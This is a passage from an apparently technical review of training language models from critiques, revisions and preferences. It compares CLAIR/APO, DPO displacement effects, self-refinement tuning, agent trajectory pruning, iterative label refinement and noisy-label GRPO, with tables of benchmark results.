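No later study seems to have repeated CUT, but several have tested parts of the comparison. Luo and colleagues tried critique prediction with the short, general critiques from their feedback-conditional experiments. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They note that the method can work well with detailed critiques, so the feedback may explain the poor result more than the method does.

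Their own method, which puts the critique in the prompt as hindsight training does, worked better with the same feedback. Even its offline stage raised accuracy slightly, whereas hindsight training had badly damaged the LLaMA2 chat model. One important difference is that Luo and colleagues trained their model on its own answers. In a smaller version of the full experiment, they replaced the reviewer-style critiques with casual remarks like those users make. Accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, still well above that of the untrained model. Such remarks would probably hurt CUT more, because "I'm not satisfied with this" doesn't help it find the faulty words.

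He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested an assumption close to the one behind CUT. They measured how the probability of each token in 400 solutions to mathematics problems changed when the prompt contained lavish praise or harsh criticism of the solution. If such feedback distinguished good steps from bad ones, praise and criticism should shift the probabilities of many tokens in opposite directions. Among tokens that responded clearly to both, more than 91% shifted in the same direction. The probabilities of words such as "But", "So" and "Therefore" changed most, while those of digits and mathematical symbols hardly changed.

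This doesn't refute CUT, whose criterion depends on the difference between the two changes. Taking logarithms, CUT marks a token if

change in log p under criticism − change in log p under praise > log λ

With λ at 1.2, the threshold is 0.18. A word whose log-probability rises by 0.5 under both kinds of feedback stays unmarked because the two changes are equal. But in the data from He and colleagues, the word "So" became clearly more likely 6,715 times under criticism and only 3,400 times under praise. Some harmless connecting words would therefore probably exceed the threshold, and CUT would penalise them as errors. He and colleagues instead reduced the training signal on the most sensitive tokens, which improved on GRPO.

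However, they deliberately kept their feedback generic, calling the whole solution brilliant or terrible without mentioning any step. They also had not trained the models to connect critiques with answers, which CUT's hindsight part does. More specific information seems to have more local effects. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a small test with Llama 3.1 8B in which the prompt either gave the user's time of day as "morning" or left it empty. The largest change in probability came at the word that named the meal, "pancakes" or "spaghetti". A critique such as "the year is wrong" is closer to this case than to general abuse, so CUT's comparison has a better chance of finding the year.

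Newer methods still use the same basic comparison. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), for instance, has a model reread its answer in two contexts that differ only in the information available to one automatic checker. It then uses the differences between the two readings to decide which tokens that checker's reward should affect.

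## Revised answers as targets or as preference pairs

In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the model being trained also wrote the revisions, so a poor result could mean the revisions were poor. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this doubt by using a much stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, as the reviser. GPT-4-turbo also answered the same prompts from scratch. The revisions gave the best results with a loss that contrasts two answers, while the fresh answers gave the best results with plain SFT.

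### Minimal edits by a stronger model

The method is called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta trained as an assistant, answered 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. GPT-4-turbo then revised each answer in the role of a teacher correcting a student. Its instructions were to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging with as few changes as possible, and to copy everything that needed no correction.

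GPT-4-turbo reasoned about what to improve and revised the answer in the same response, without a separate critique. Only the revision went into the training data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that broke the required format or changed the answer's length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs.

In one example, a user asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. Llama's answer gives the number of restaurants in Paris as two, then as three a line later. The revision corrects the first number. It also adds a percentage and a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which doesn't fix an error but may count as more engaging.

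Three other datasets used the same prompts. The table gives the share of distinct tokens the two answers in a pair have in common and the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Dataset | Worse answer | Better answer | Shared tokens (%) | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions (CLAIR) | Llama's | GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 43 | 1,108 |
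| Judged, on-policy | Llama's | Llama's, chosen by GPT-4-turbo | 39 | 1,258 |
| Judged, off-policy | Another model's | Another model's | 18 | 1,203 |
| Fresh answers | Llama's | GPT-4-turbo's, from scratch | 24 | 1,607 |

The edits were "minimal" only relative to the fresh answers. A revision shared barely more tokens with its original than two separate Llama answers shared with each other, but the fresh answers were much further from the originals. GPT-4-turbo wrote both the revisions and the fresh answers, so comparing the two datasets shows the effect of revising an answer rather than writing a new one.

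### A direction for each answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each dataset with five losses, including SFT on the better answer and DPO. They designed two of the others, which they call Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), to control whether each answer becomes more or less likely. Let r be β times an answer's log-ratio, so that r is positive when the answer has become more likely since training began. The loss for pairs with a good better answer is

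APO-zero loss = −σ(r of better answer) + σ(r of worse answer)

The first term falls only when the better answer becomes more likely, and the second only when the worse answer becomes less likely. DPO instead has a single term for the difference between the two.

This is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because at the start of training, when both values of r are zero, the APO-zero update points in the same direction as the DPO update and is half the size. The updates differ later because each APO-zero term has its own weight, σ(r) × (1 − σ(r)), which shrinks as r moves away from zero.

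Suppose r has fallen to −1 for the better answer and −4 for the worse one. DPO then pushes the better answer up and the worse one down with the same weight of 0.047, so it does little to restore the better answer. APO-zero pushes the better answer up with a weight of 0.197 and the worse one down with a weight of 0.018. With β at 0.1, these values of r correspond to log-ratios of −10 and −40, which are not extreme for answers of several hundred tokens.

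Measurements on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset fit this arithmetic. DPO at first behaved like APO-zero, which kept the probabilities of both answers highest. It later behaved more like APO-down, the other new loss, which pushed them lowest.

APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers that of the worse one more. This is useful when even the better answer is worse than what the model already writes. In the off-policy judged data, models weaker than Llama had written about 80% of the better answers, and APO-down gave the best results on that data. The fifth loss, a paired version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), resembles APO-zero but is meant to raise the better answer's r above β times the model's KL divergence from its starting point instead of above zero.

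### Revisions against fresh answers

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version, which has different questions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained for 18 passes through the data, saved a checkpoint after each, and reported the highest score. The table gives the best gain in percentage points.

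| Loss | Revisions, August | Revisions, June | Fresh, August | Fresh, June | Judged on-policy, August | Judged on-policy, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.70 | 0.95 | 5.05 | 2.45 | 4.20 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 5.05 | 0.55 | −3.10 | −5.00 | 5.20 | 4.00 |
| Paired KTO | 4.65 | 2.15 | 2.25 | −1.20 | 5.05 | 2.45 |
| APO-zero | 5.95 | 7.65 | −4.85 | −1.70 | 5.35 | 4.65 |
| APO-down | −1.20 | −1.05 | 1.65 | −6.50 | 4.25 | 3.65 |

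When models were trained on fresh answers, SFT did better than every contrastive loss on both versions of the test. With DPO, even the best of the 18 checkpoints scored lower than the model before training. When models were trained on revisions, APO-zero scored highest on both versions, and its gain of 7.65 points on the June version closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo.

The evidence that DPO makes better use of revisions than SFT is weaker. DPO led by more than two points in August but trailed slightly in June. Averaged over all 18 checkpoints, DPO scored 2.77 to SFT's 0.92 in August and −1.68 to SFT's −1.63 in June. Under DPO, the revisions were no better than pairs of Llama's own answers ranked by a judge, and in June they were much worse. CLAIR's advantage therefore depends on using it with APO-zero.

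Reporting the best checkpoint inflates every method's result, because it selects the checkpoint by its score on the test itself. For APO-zero on revisions, the average gain across the 18 scores on the June test was 2.93 points, with a standard deviation of 1.98. If those scores varied only by chance, the best would typically be about 3.6 points above the average. The June test has 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

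The June result for SFT on revisions needs a further check because it differs between versions of the paper. In the 2024 preprint, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues reported the same best gain (0.65), average (−0.91) and standard deviation for SFT on revisions as for SFT on judged on-policy pairs. The version published in 2025 changes the best gain for revisions to 0.95 and the average to −1.63, and the table and text above use these newer figures. The August figures are the same in both versions.

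SFT may also have been at a disadvantage because all five losses used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is low for SFT. SFT on revisions made answers an average of 6,108 characters longer at the two best checkpoints, compared with 966 for DPO and 520 for APO-zero. An increase this large suggests that some answers failed to stop, which would be weak evidence about how much a model could learn from the corrections themselves.

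About half of the 7.65-point gain came from trivia questions, on which accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. But accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

### What each loss learns from an edit

A contrastive loss can use any difference between two answers to widen the margin. If GPT-4-turbo corrects the number of restaurants and changes little else, the correction makes up much of the difference. If it writes a new answer, the difference also includes GPT-4-turbo's usual length, layout and phrasing. Training with DPO or APO-zero can then lower the loss by pushing the model being trained away from its own style, whether or not its answers improve.

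The probabilities measured during training support this explanation. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that these probabilities moved in very similar ways on the revisions and on the fresh answers, although the test results were nearly opposite. How the answers in each pair differed seems to have mattered more than how far the probabilities moved.

Keeping the model's own text is a disadvantage for SFT. If the reviser replaces one 20-token sentence in a 300-token answer, the SFT loss on the revision has 280 terms for text the model wrote itself, including any mistakes the reviser missed, and only 20 for the correction. DPO has less of this problem because everything before the first edit is identical in both answers and cancels out of the margin. With a fresh answer from GPT-4-turbo, every token in the SFT target comes from a stronger model.

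This seems to conflict with the earlier studies of summaries and code, in which edited model outputs made better SFT targets than texts written from scratch. But those studies compared the edited outputs with human-written summaries and reference programs, which were hard for the models to imitate. The summarising model also improved when trained on uncorrected summaries, so it could still learn from ordinary model-written text, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct had much less to gain from text like its own.

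### When DPO lowers both probabilities

Near-identical answers help a contrastive loss to find the correction, but they can also make the better answer less likely. A little geometry shows when this happens. For each answer, the gradient g is the direction in the model's parameters that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_better − g_worse, so, up to a common factor,

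change in log p(better) = |g_better|² − g_better · g_worse

change in log p(worse) = g_better · g_worse − |g_worse|²

Suppose the gradients for the better and worse answers have lengths 2 and 3, with a cosine of 0.9 between them. Their inner product is 5.4. The better answer's log-probability changes by 4 − 5.4 = −1.4 and the worse answer's by 5.4 − 9 = −3.6. The margin grows by 2.2 while both answers become less likely.

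*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement and derives a similar condition for other margin losses. As a remedy, it suggests weighting the two pushes in inverse proportion to the lengths of their gradients. In the example, the better answer would get 1.5 times the weight of the worse one, so its log-probability would rise by 0.6 while the worse answer's would fall by 0.9.

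The condition also suggests why DPO might raise a revision's probability at first and lower it later. Unlikely text tends to have a larger gradient. Early in training, the revision is less likely than the original answer, which helps keep the revision's probability from falling. As DPO makes the original less likely, the original's gradient grows and can start to lower the revision's probability. This explanation would fit the pattern that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured, though they did not test it.

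Razin and colleagues showed that the preferred answer's probability can fall even with short answers and little data. They trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and much of the lost probability moved to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

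The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced the model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Making one refusal less likely also made the other less likely, and the probability shifted to answers that complied.

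It is less clear which pairs cause the better answer's probability to fall. Pal and colleagues, who described the problem in early 2024, linked it to pairs with a small edit distance between the two answers, which would make minimal revisions especially risky. Razin and colleagues tested this by training on groups of 512 pairs from ordinary preference datasets and found that edit distance did not predict the fall.

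A score based on the model's internal vectors was a more reliable warning than a count of changed characters. The score is the dot product of the two answers' summed vectors, minus the squared length of the better answer's sum. It has the same form as the entanglement condition, with internal vectors in place of gradients. Near-copies may still be risky, because ordinary datasets probably contain too few of them to show it.

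Pairs in which the worse answer was longer tended to have high scores. Revisers often add text, as in the Paris example, so the better answer is often the longer one. This may help explain why revisions are less dangerous than their similarity to the originals suggests.

DPO's effect on an answer is harder to predict because it also depends on the other training pairs. In experiments from *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO step on one pair worked as intended, but it also raised the probability of answers similar to the preferred one. Across a large dataset, this effect could lower the probability of an answer that another pair was meant to make more likely.

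Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to DPO's derivation. The original objective penalises departures from the starting model over all possible answers, but they prove that the same loss also follows from a defective objective that penalises departures only on answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high, the best policy for the defective objective gives both answers in the pair at most 1/e, or about 37%, of their starting probability. In the Suez example, the correct revision's probability would fall from 0.010 to 0.0037 or less.

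The figure of 1/e comes from t × log t, the function that the KL divergence applies to t, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. This function, and so the penalty, is lowest at t = 1/e, when the answer has lost almost two-thirds of its probability. Pipano and colleagues replace the function with (log t)² / 2, which is lowest when the probability has not changed. Their loss, SquaredPO, is DPO with β divided by t for each answer, so β doubles for an answer that has lost half its probability. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO reduced the displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

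The lost probability can only do damage if a third answer can gain it, which is impossible when there are only two possible outputs. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Because the probabilities of the two labels sum to one, widening the margin between them in favor of the correct label makes that label more likely. DPO alone reached 89.5% accuracy, close to SFT's 89.9%.

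### Adding imitation to the contrast

The usual remedy is to add an SFT term for the better answer:

combined loss = DPO loss + α × SFT loss on the better answer

The constant α sets how much the better answer's own probability counts in the combined loss. In the Suez example, DPO alone gave outcomes B and C the same loss, although the revision became less likely in B. With α at 0.1, the combined loss is 1.078 for B and 0.848 for C. Outcome A had a higher loss than B under DPO alone, but its combined loss is lower, at 0.990.

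Pal and colleagues proposed a narrower correction called DPO-Positive. It subtracts a penalty from the margin, but only if the better answer is less likely than it was before training. The penalty is a constant λ times the drop in log-probability. With λ at 5, the margin for outcome B shrinks from 2.079 to 0.964, below outcome A's 1.124. The developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, chose this loss for their final preference training. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) recommends it particularly for pairs that differ little, which would include minimal revisions. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) objects that it otherwise shares DPO's problem, since the penalty vanishes once the better answer returns to its starting probability.

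An SFT term brings back the weakness of imitation, because it also trains the model on any mistakes in the revision. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues make the related objection that methods that always raise the preferred answer's probability can harm a model that already writes better answers than that one.

Choosing better pairs may help more than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by running ordinary DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores. Most of those pairs contrasted a refusal with an answer that complied, which was the difference the model needed to learn.

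### SFT on a teacher's revisions, then DPO on the model's own

Developers can also use the two kinds of training one after the other. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback*, with a method they call Self-Refinement Tuning. Tulu2-7B, an open assistant model, answered 25,000 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo listed each answer's weaknesses, suggested improvements, scored the answer from 1 to 10 and wrote an improved version. In the first stage, the researchers used SFT to train models of three sizes on about 22,000 of these sequences of answer, feedback and revision.

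Unlike an ordinary corrected demonstration, each sequence contained the original answer, the critique and the revision, and the loss covered all three. The model therefore learned to answer, criticise its answer and revise it. In the second stage, it did this for 75,000 new instructions. Hu and colleagues kept about 63,000 pairs in which the model had scored the revision higher than the first answer, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the revisions.

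The table gives average scores on four tests of mathematics, reasoning, multilingual question answering and open-ended requests.

| Model size | Before | After SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's feedback | After DPO on the model's own revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 50.7 | 54.4 | 53.4 |
| 13 billion | 56.9 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| 70 billion | 70.4 | 74.1 | 75.1 |

The first stage raised every model's score by about four points. The second helped the two larger models a little and made the smallest one worse. The smallest model's own revisions may have been too poor to learn from, although Hu and colleagues did not measure their quality separately.

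Part of the gain comes from the test procedure. Self-Refinement models wrote an answer, criticised it and were scored only on their revision, whereas the original models answered once. The scores therefore don't show how much the models' first answers improved. In the earlier study of Reddit summaries, training GPT-3 to write a critique and then a revision had worked much worse than training on revisions alone. A stronger starting model and GPT-4 Turbo's critiques may explain the different results.

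The study also doesn't show whether SFT or DPO makes better use of a revision. The two stages used different revisers and different instructions, and no experiment in it applied DPO to GPT-4 Turbo's revisions or SFT to the model's own. The study does give a practical reason for the order, since a model needs to learn how to revise before it can produce its own preference pairs.

Nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from the first revision. On a sample of 1,000 answers, the average score rose from 5.42 to 6.93 after one revision, then stayed between 6.85 and 7.04 over three more. Hu and colleagues scored the original and the revision separately because GPT-4 Turbo sometimes gave a revision a higher score when the input included its earlier feedback, regardless of the revision's quality.

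### The same edits to an agent's work

A more direct comparison comes from work on language-model agents, which search the web and use other tools over many rounds. The records of these rounds, called trajectories, often include failed searches and repeated checks. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes such steps and uses the shortened trajectories both as SFT targets and as the preferred examples in DPO pairs.

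GPT-5.4 marked which rounds produced a fact that a later round needed, and a program made the edits from these marks rather than from a conventional written critique. The mildest edit, leaf pruning, removes rounds that nothing later depends on. A stricter version also merges parallel searches that feed the same later step. For comparison, a cruder method had a language model mark each round "keep" or "remove" without mapping the dependencies.

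All the SFT models started from Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that handles images and text, and trained on 6,196 trajectories. The DPO runs in the table started from the SFT model trained on the unedited trajectories and used only the pairs that an edit had changed. Accuracy is the average over four question-answering tests, and token counts are in thousands per question.

| Edit | SFT accuracy (%) | SFT tokens | DPO accuracy (%) | DPO tokens |
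|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 20.9 | | |
| Leaf pruning | 50.0 | 14.7 | 47.2 | 4.8 |
| Pruning and strict merging | 48.2 | 15.8 | 48.9 | 4.5 |
| Keep-or-remove deletion | 44.3 | 19.5 | Diverged | Diverged |

DPO shortened the agents' work far more than SFT did, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. This is to be expected, because both trajectories in a preference pair end in the same answer, so the main thing DPO can learn from comparing them is to take fewer steps. SFT on a pruned trajectory also shows the agent a complete, successful search.

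The differences in accuracy are small and depend on the checkpoint. The pruned SFT model scored 50.0% at training step 600 but 46.5% at step 800, and Chen and colleagues chose the better checkpoint using the same four tests. They evaluated the unedited model at only one checkpoint. The reduction in tokens is much too large for the choice of checkpoint to explain.

DPO diverged only on the pairs made by crude deletion, and the resulting agent kept working until it hit its length limit. These deletions removed the most material, including rounds whose facts the agent used later, so the preferred trajectories sometimes relied on information the agent had never looked up. The DPO loss already included the usual remedy, an SFT term, with a weight of 0.5, but this did not prevent the failure.

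Training on the same pairs did not diverge when DPO started from a model that had already been through SFT on the crudely shortened trajectories. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from that model's low starting level, and token use fell by about three-quarters. Chen and colleagues attribute the original failure to pairs that pushed the model too far from what it normally wrote. SFT had brought the model closer to the preferred trajectories before DPO began, but it could not restore the missing facts. The final accuracy of about 46% was still below that of the agent trained on unedited work.

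## Unreliable supervisors: correcting the dataset or training on preferences

A revision helps only if it is better than the answer it replaces, and on hard tasks the person or model judging this will often be wrong. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested which use of feedback still works when the supervisor makes mistakes, comparing DPO with their own method, iterative label refinement (ILR). ILR uses the supervisor's judgements to replace bad answers in the SFT dataset, then trains a new model on the repaired data.

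The feedback in this study is a choice between two answers, with no written critique. The study is still relevant to critiques because a developer who has one must also choose between using it to correct the training targets and training the model directly on the contrast between better and worse answers. The replacement answers in ILR serve as corrected demonstrations, although the model that writes them sees neither a critique nor the old answer.

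### A supervisor that is often wrong

Measuring the harm from mistakes requires tasks with known solutions and a supervisor without access to them. Ye and colleagues used a small language model to supervise a larger one. They fine-tuned the small model on correct demonstrations, had it answer new questions, and used its answers, mistakes included, as the larger model's SFT data. They also trained a version of the small model to choose between two answers, using pairs made up of a correct demonstration and a poorer answer from a half-trained model.

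The three tasks were GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems; BIRD, which requires writing database queries in SQL; and SaferPaca, which mixes everyday instructions with unsafe requests that a model should refuse. The models were Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, where the number before "B" is the parameter count in billions.

After SFT on the flawed answers, the larger model did better than its supervisor on every task, an effect researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. But it still did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations, because it had also learned to imitate the supervisor's mistakes. The second stage of training was supposed to remove those mistakes.

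### One round of label refinement

Suppose the question is how many pens a shop has left if it starts with seven packs of 12 and sells five pens. The answer is 79, but the small model's demonstration leaves out the sale and gives 84.

A round of ILR first splits the dataset in half. A separate copy of the large model trains on each half, then answers the questions in the other half. The copy that has not seen the pen question in training may well answer 79. The supervisor compares this with the stored answer of 84, and if it prefers 79, the new answer replaces the old one. At most 15% of the answers may change in a round, so if the supervisor accepts more replacements than that, only the ones it is most confident about go in. Finally, a fresh copy of the pretrained model trains on the whole updated dataset.

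Ye and colleagues call the division into halves cross-labelling. It matters because a model trained on "84" may simply repeat it when asked the same question. Any general improvement in its arithmetic shows mainly on questions it has not practised. The experiments with a small supervisor also skipped new answers that hardly differed from the old ones, such as those with the same final number.

ILR retrains from the pretrained model, so mistakes learned in earlier rounds persist only if they are still in the data. DPO continues from the previous round's model, so it has to undo those mistakes. ILR requires more computation, however, because every round trains two models just to propose answers.

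### How good the supervisor has to be

Ye and colleagues expect the dataset to improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. The exact threshold depends on the new answers. Let u be the number of questions where the old answer is wrong and the new one right, and v the number where the reverse holds. Leaving aside the 15% limit, the dataset gains correct answers if

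supervisor's accuracy > v / (u + v)

With 200 flawed answers (u) and 200 good ones (v), a supervisor who is right 60% of the time repairs 120 answers and spoils 80, for a net gain of 40. With u at 100 and v at 300, the same supervisor repairs 60 and spoils 120, for a net loss of 60. The accuracy needed to break even has risen from 50% to 75%. As the stored answers improve, there are fewer to repair and more to spoil, so a supervisor who was accurate enough in the first round may not be in the sixth.

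Replacing answers without asking the supervisor would change the total by u − v. When Ye and colleagues replaced a fixed share of answers with new ones this way each round, the trained models got worse. They suggest the cause was model collapse, the deterioration that can follow repeated training on unselected model output. So the supervisor's choices were necessary even though many were wrong.

A theoretical paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), gives a reason to expect a limit to such repairs. In its analysis, a strong model that corrects weak answers infers the task from those answers. If they partly suggest the wrong task, the corrections keep some of that bias. The analysis covers refinement in which no supervisor chooses between answers, so it applies to ILR only by analogy. Still, it fits the fact that a model can remove accidental errors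 more easily than consistent ones.

### Refinement kept improving and DPO did not

Ye and colleagues ran both methods in four combinations of task and models. For each combination, the table gives the approximate range of results in their charts across both methods and six rounds, so any gain could have been no larger than about the width of that range.

| Task | Supervisor | Trained model | Measure | Plotted range (%) |
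|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2B | 7B | Correct answers | 35–38.5 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 70B | Correct answers | 66–72 |
| BIRD | 2B | 70B | Correct query results | 36–44 |
| SaferPaca | 2B | 7B | Win rate judged by GPT-4o | 59–67 |

ILR improved the model in all four settings, while DPO improved it little or not at all and sometimes made it worse. ILR outperformed DPO by a few percentage points each time. On GSM8K, ILR gained more with the 70-billion-parameter model than with the smaller one. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that ILR benefits from scale, though the supervisor was also larger.

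With a reliable supervisor, whose comparisons on GSM8K always favoured the correct answer, DPO improved the model whether SFT had used the full set of flawed demonstrations or only the correct ones in that set. ILR was unnecessary when the demonstrations were good too. When they were flawed, both methods helped, but ILR improved the model more with the same number of comparisons. So ILR's advantage comes partly from the bad demonstrations, not only from DPO's sensitivity to bad comparisons.

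### The dilemma over regularisation

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to overoptimisation. Training on preferences raises a reward that only approximates what the developer wants, and beyond some point the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. DPO's KL penalty limits overoptimisation, and a larger β strengthens the penalty.

The formula for the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), which shows why no single β is satisfactory. For example, a question might have only two possible answers, whose rewards differ by 1. In one case, the model initially gives the right answer 10% of the time and the feedback correctly favours it. In the other, the model initially gives the right answer 90% of the time and the feedback mistakenly favours the wrong one.

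| β | Right answers after correct feedback (from 10%) | Right answers after mistaken feedback (from 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.04% |

With β at 1, mistaken feedback does limited damage, but the model is still wrong three times out of four after correct feedback. With β at 0.1, the model follows the supervisor's feedback almost completely, whether it is right or wrong. Real training stops well short of these limits, but the experiments on GSM8K showed the same trade-off. When every comparison was correct, smaller values of β gave better results. When the small model made the comparisons, small values made the trained model worse, and DPO helped only within a narrow range of larger values.

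A model that has learned from flawed demonstrations needs to change a lot, which a large β prevents. ILR doesn't penalize this change. After only one round, its models were much further from the original SFT model in KL divergence than the DPO models were. Some of that distance is to be expected, because two models trained separately from the same starting point will differ anyway.

One likely reason ILR withstands mistaken choices is that SFT has a fixed target. The absence of a penalty doesn't explain why ILR withstands them. If the supervisor wrongly prefers a wordy answer, ILR trains the model to imitate that answer, whereas DPO can keep widening the margin between the two answers and make the model wordier than either.

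### Supervisors with two minutes per answer

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people in place of the small model. Workers recruited online spent one to two minutes answering each of 1,000 everyday instructions. They were capable of the tasks, so the time limit was meant to produce errors. One worker, asked to explain the concept of a random forest, described a natural forest missing from maps. In a later comparison, a worker replaced this answer with a model's explanation of the machine learning method.

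Each method received 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds, and workers had 30 to 60 seconds for each one. ILR could replace at most 10% of the answers per round. The trained model was Llama 3 70B, and GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval's prompts.

ILR improved the model quickly and in both rounds. DPO with a small β improved it quickly and then levelled off, while DPO with a large β improved it slowly. All the plotted win rates lay between roughly 40% and 50%. The comparison was slightly unfair to some of the DPO runs. Workers compared answers only for the run with β at 0.1, and the other DPO runs reused those choices, so in the second round they were trained on another model's answers.

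The human study's results looked most like the simulations with flawed demonstrations and reliable comparisons. People could apparently tell which of two everyday answers was better even when they were in a hurry. The study is therefore good evidence about bad demonstrations but weaker evidence about bad comparisons.

In both rounds, workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions. But they chose model answers less often in the second round, and if that trend continued, ILR would have fewer human answers to replace. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model's answers may have become too complex to judge quickly, or may not have been consistently better than the human ones. Some decline is also to be expected because the first round had already replaced up to 100 of the human answers that workers rejected most confidently.

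The study has two larger limits. Ye and colleagues focused on DPO and did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, in which the model being trained keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score. They also used tasks that were easy to check, because they needed to know the correct answers to measure progress. Supervisors who fail because a task is too hard for them may make different mistakes from small models or hurried people.

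BIRD was harder to check than it seemed. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 600 of its training questions and corrected 372 (62%). An earlier independent check corrected 32% of the questions in a test set drawn from BIRD. The "correct" demonstrations and test answers that Ye and colleagues used for this task were therefore probably often wrong, although these errors would have affected ILR and DPO alike.

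### Wrong labels in online reinforcement learning

Later studies have tested unreliable supervision with GRPO, usually using a checker that scores each answer against a stored label. The mistakes can be in the labels or in the checker.

Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected BIRD questions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original labels, and an algorithm designed to compensate for wrong labels did not reliably make up the loss. On mathematics problems with half the labels wrong, five modified algorithms did about as well as ordinary GRPO. Correcting the data worked better than changing the algorithm, but people had to write and check every correction, which costs far more than having them choose between two answers.

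They also found that a model very easily learns to repeat its own mistakes when they are used as labels. When all the labels were wrong answers that the same base model had written, its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels, because it already tended to give those answers. Training then reinforced the mistakes and reduced exploration. ILR runs a similar risk whenever the supervisor accepts a wrong answer from the model. Cross-labelling only partly lowers this risk, since the two copies share the same pretraining and may make the same mistake.

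In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) corrected labels during GRPO training itself. They noticed that early in training a model also improves on questions with wrong labels, because what it learns from correctly labeled questions carries over. Their method, Online Label Refinement, tracks the model's most common answer to each question. That answer replaces the label if its share of the model's answers has been rising and it was also the most common answer in more of the earlier rounds than any other.

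In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six tests. The method helped whether the wrong labels were answers the model itself produced or ones it never produced.

| Training, with half the labels wrong | Labels the model never produces (%) | Labels the model does produce (%) |
|---|---|---|
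| GRPO | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| GRPO with Online Label Refinement | 44.9 | 41.9 |

No outside supervisor approves these replacements, which seems to contradict the finding by Ye and colleagues that unsupervised replacement makes models worse. The selection of questions probably explains the difference, because among those that met both conditions, the most common answer was right more than 90% of the time. Ignoring the labels and always rewarding the most common answer gave only 36.9%, hardly better than training on the faulty labels. With 90% of the labels wrong in the more harmful way, the refined model reached 25.1%, about where it had started.

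Choosing the most common answer works for mathematics because many different solutions end in the same number. On open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter of complaint, two good responses rarely match, so something like the supervisor's choice in ILR would still be necessary. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for reinforcement learning with little labelled data, later included online label correction as one way to reassess labels during training.

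### When mistakes are harmless

Other experiments with online reinforcement learning found much more tolerance of wrong labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported that GRPO with up to 30% wrong labels did nearly as well as with correct ones in most settings. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with 70% of labels wrong, while Llama models deteriorated at 50%. With 70% wrong, a small Llama model learned best after extra pretraining on mathematics followed by SFT on verified solutions with the reasoning written out. SFT on the final solutions alone worked less well, so good demonstrations still mattered when the later feedback was poor.

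Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers and reconciled many of their results by looking at the kind of error. If errors are random, they scale the training signal by

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

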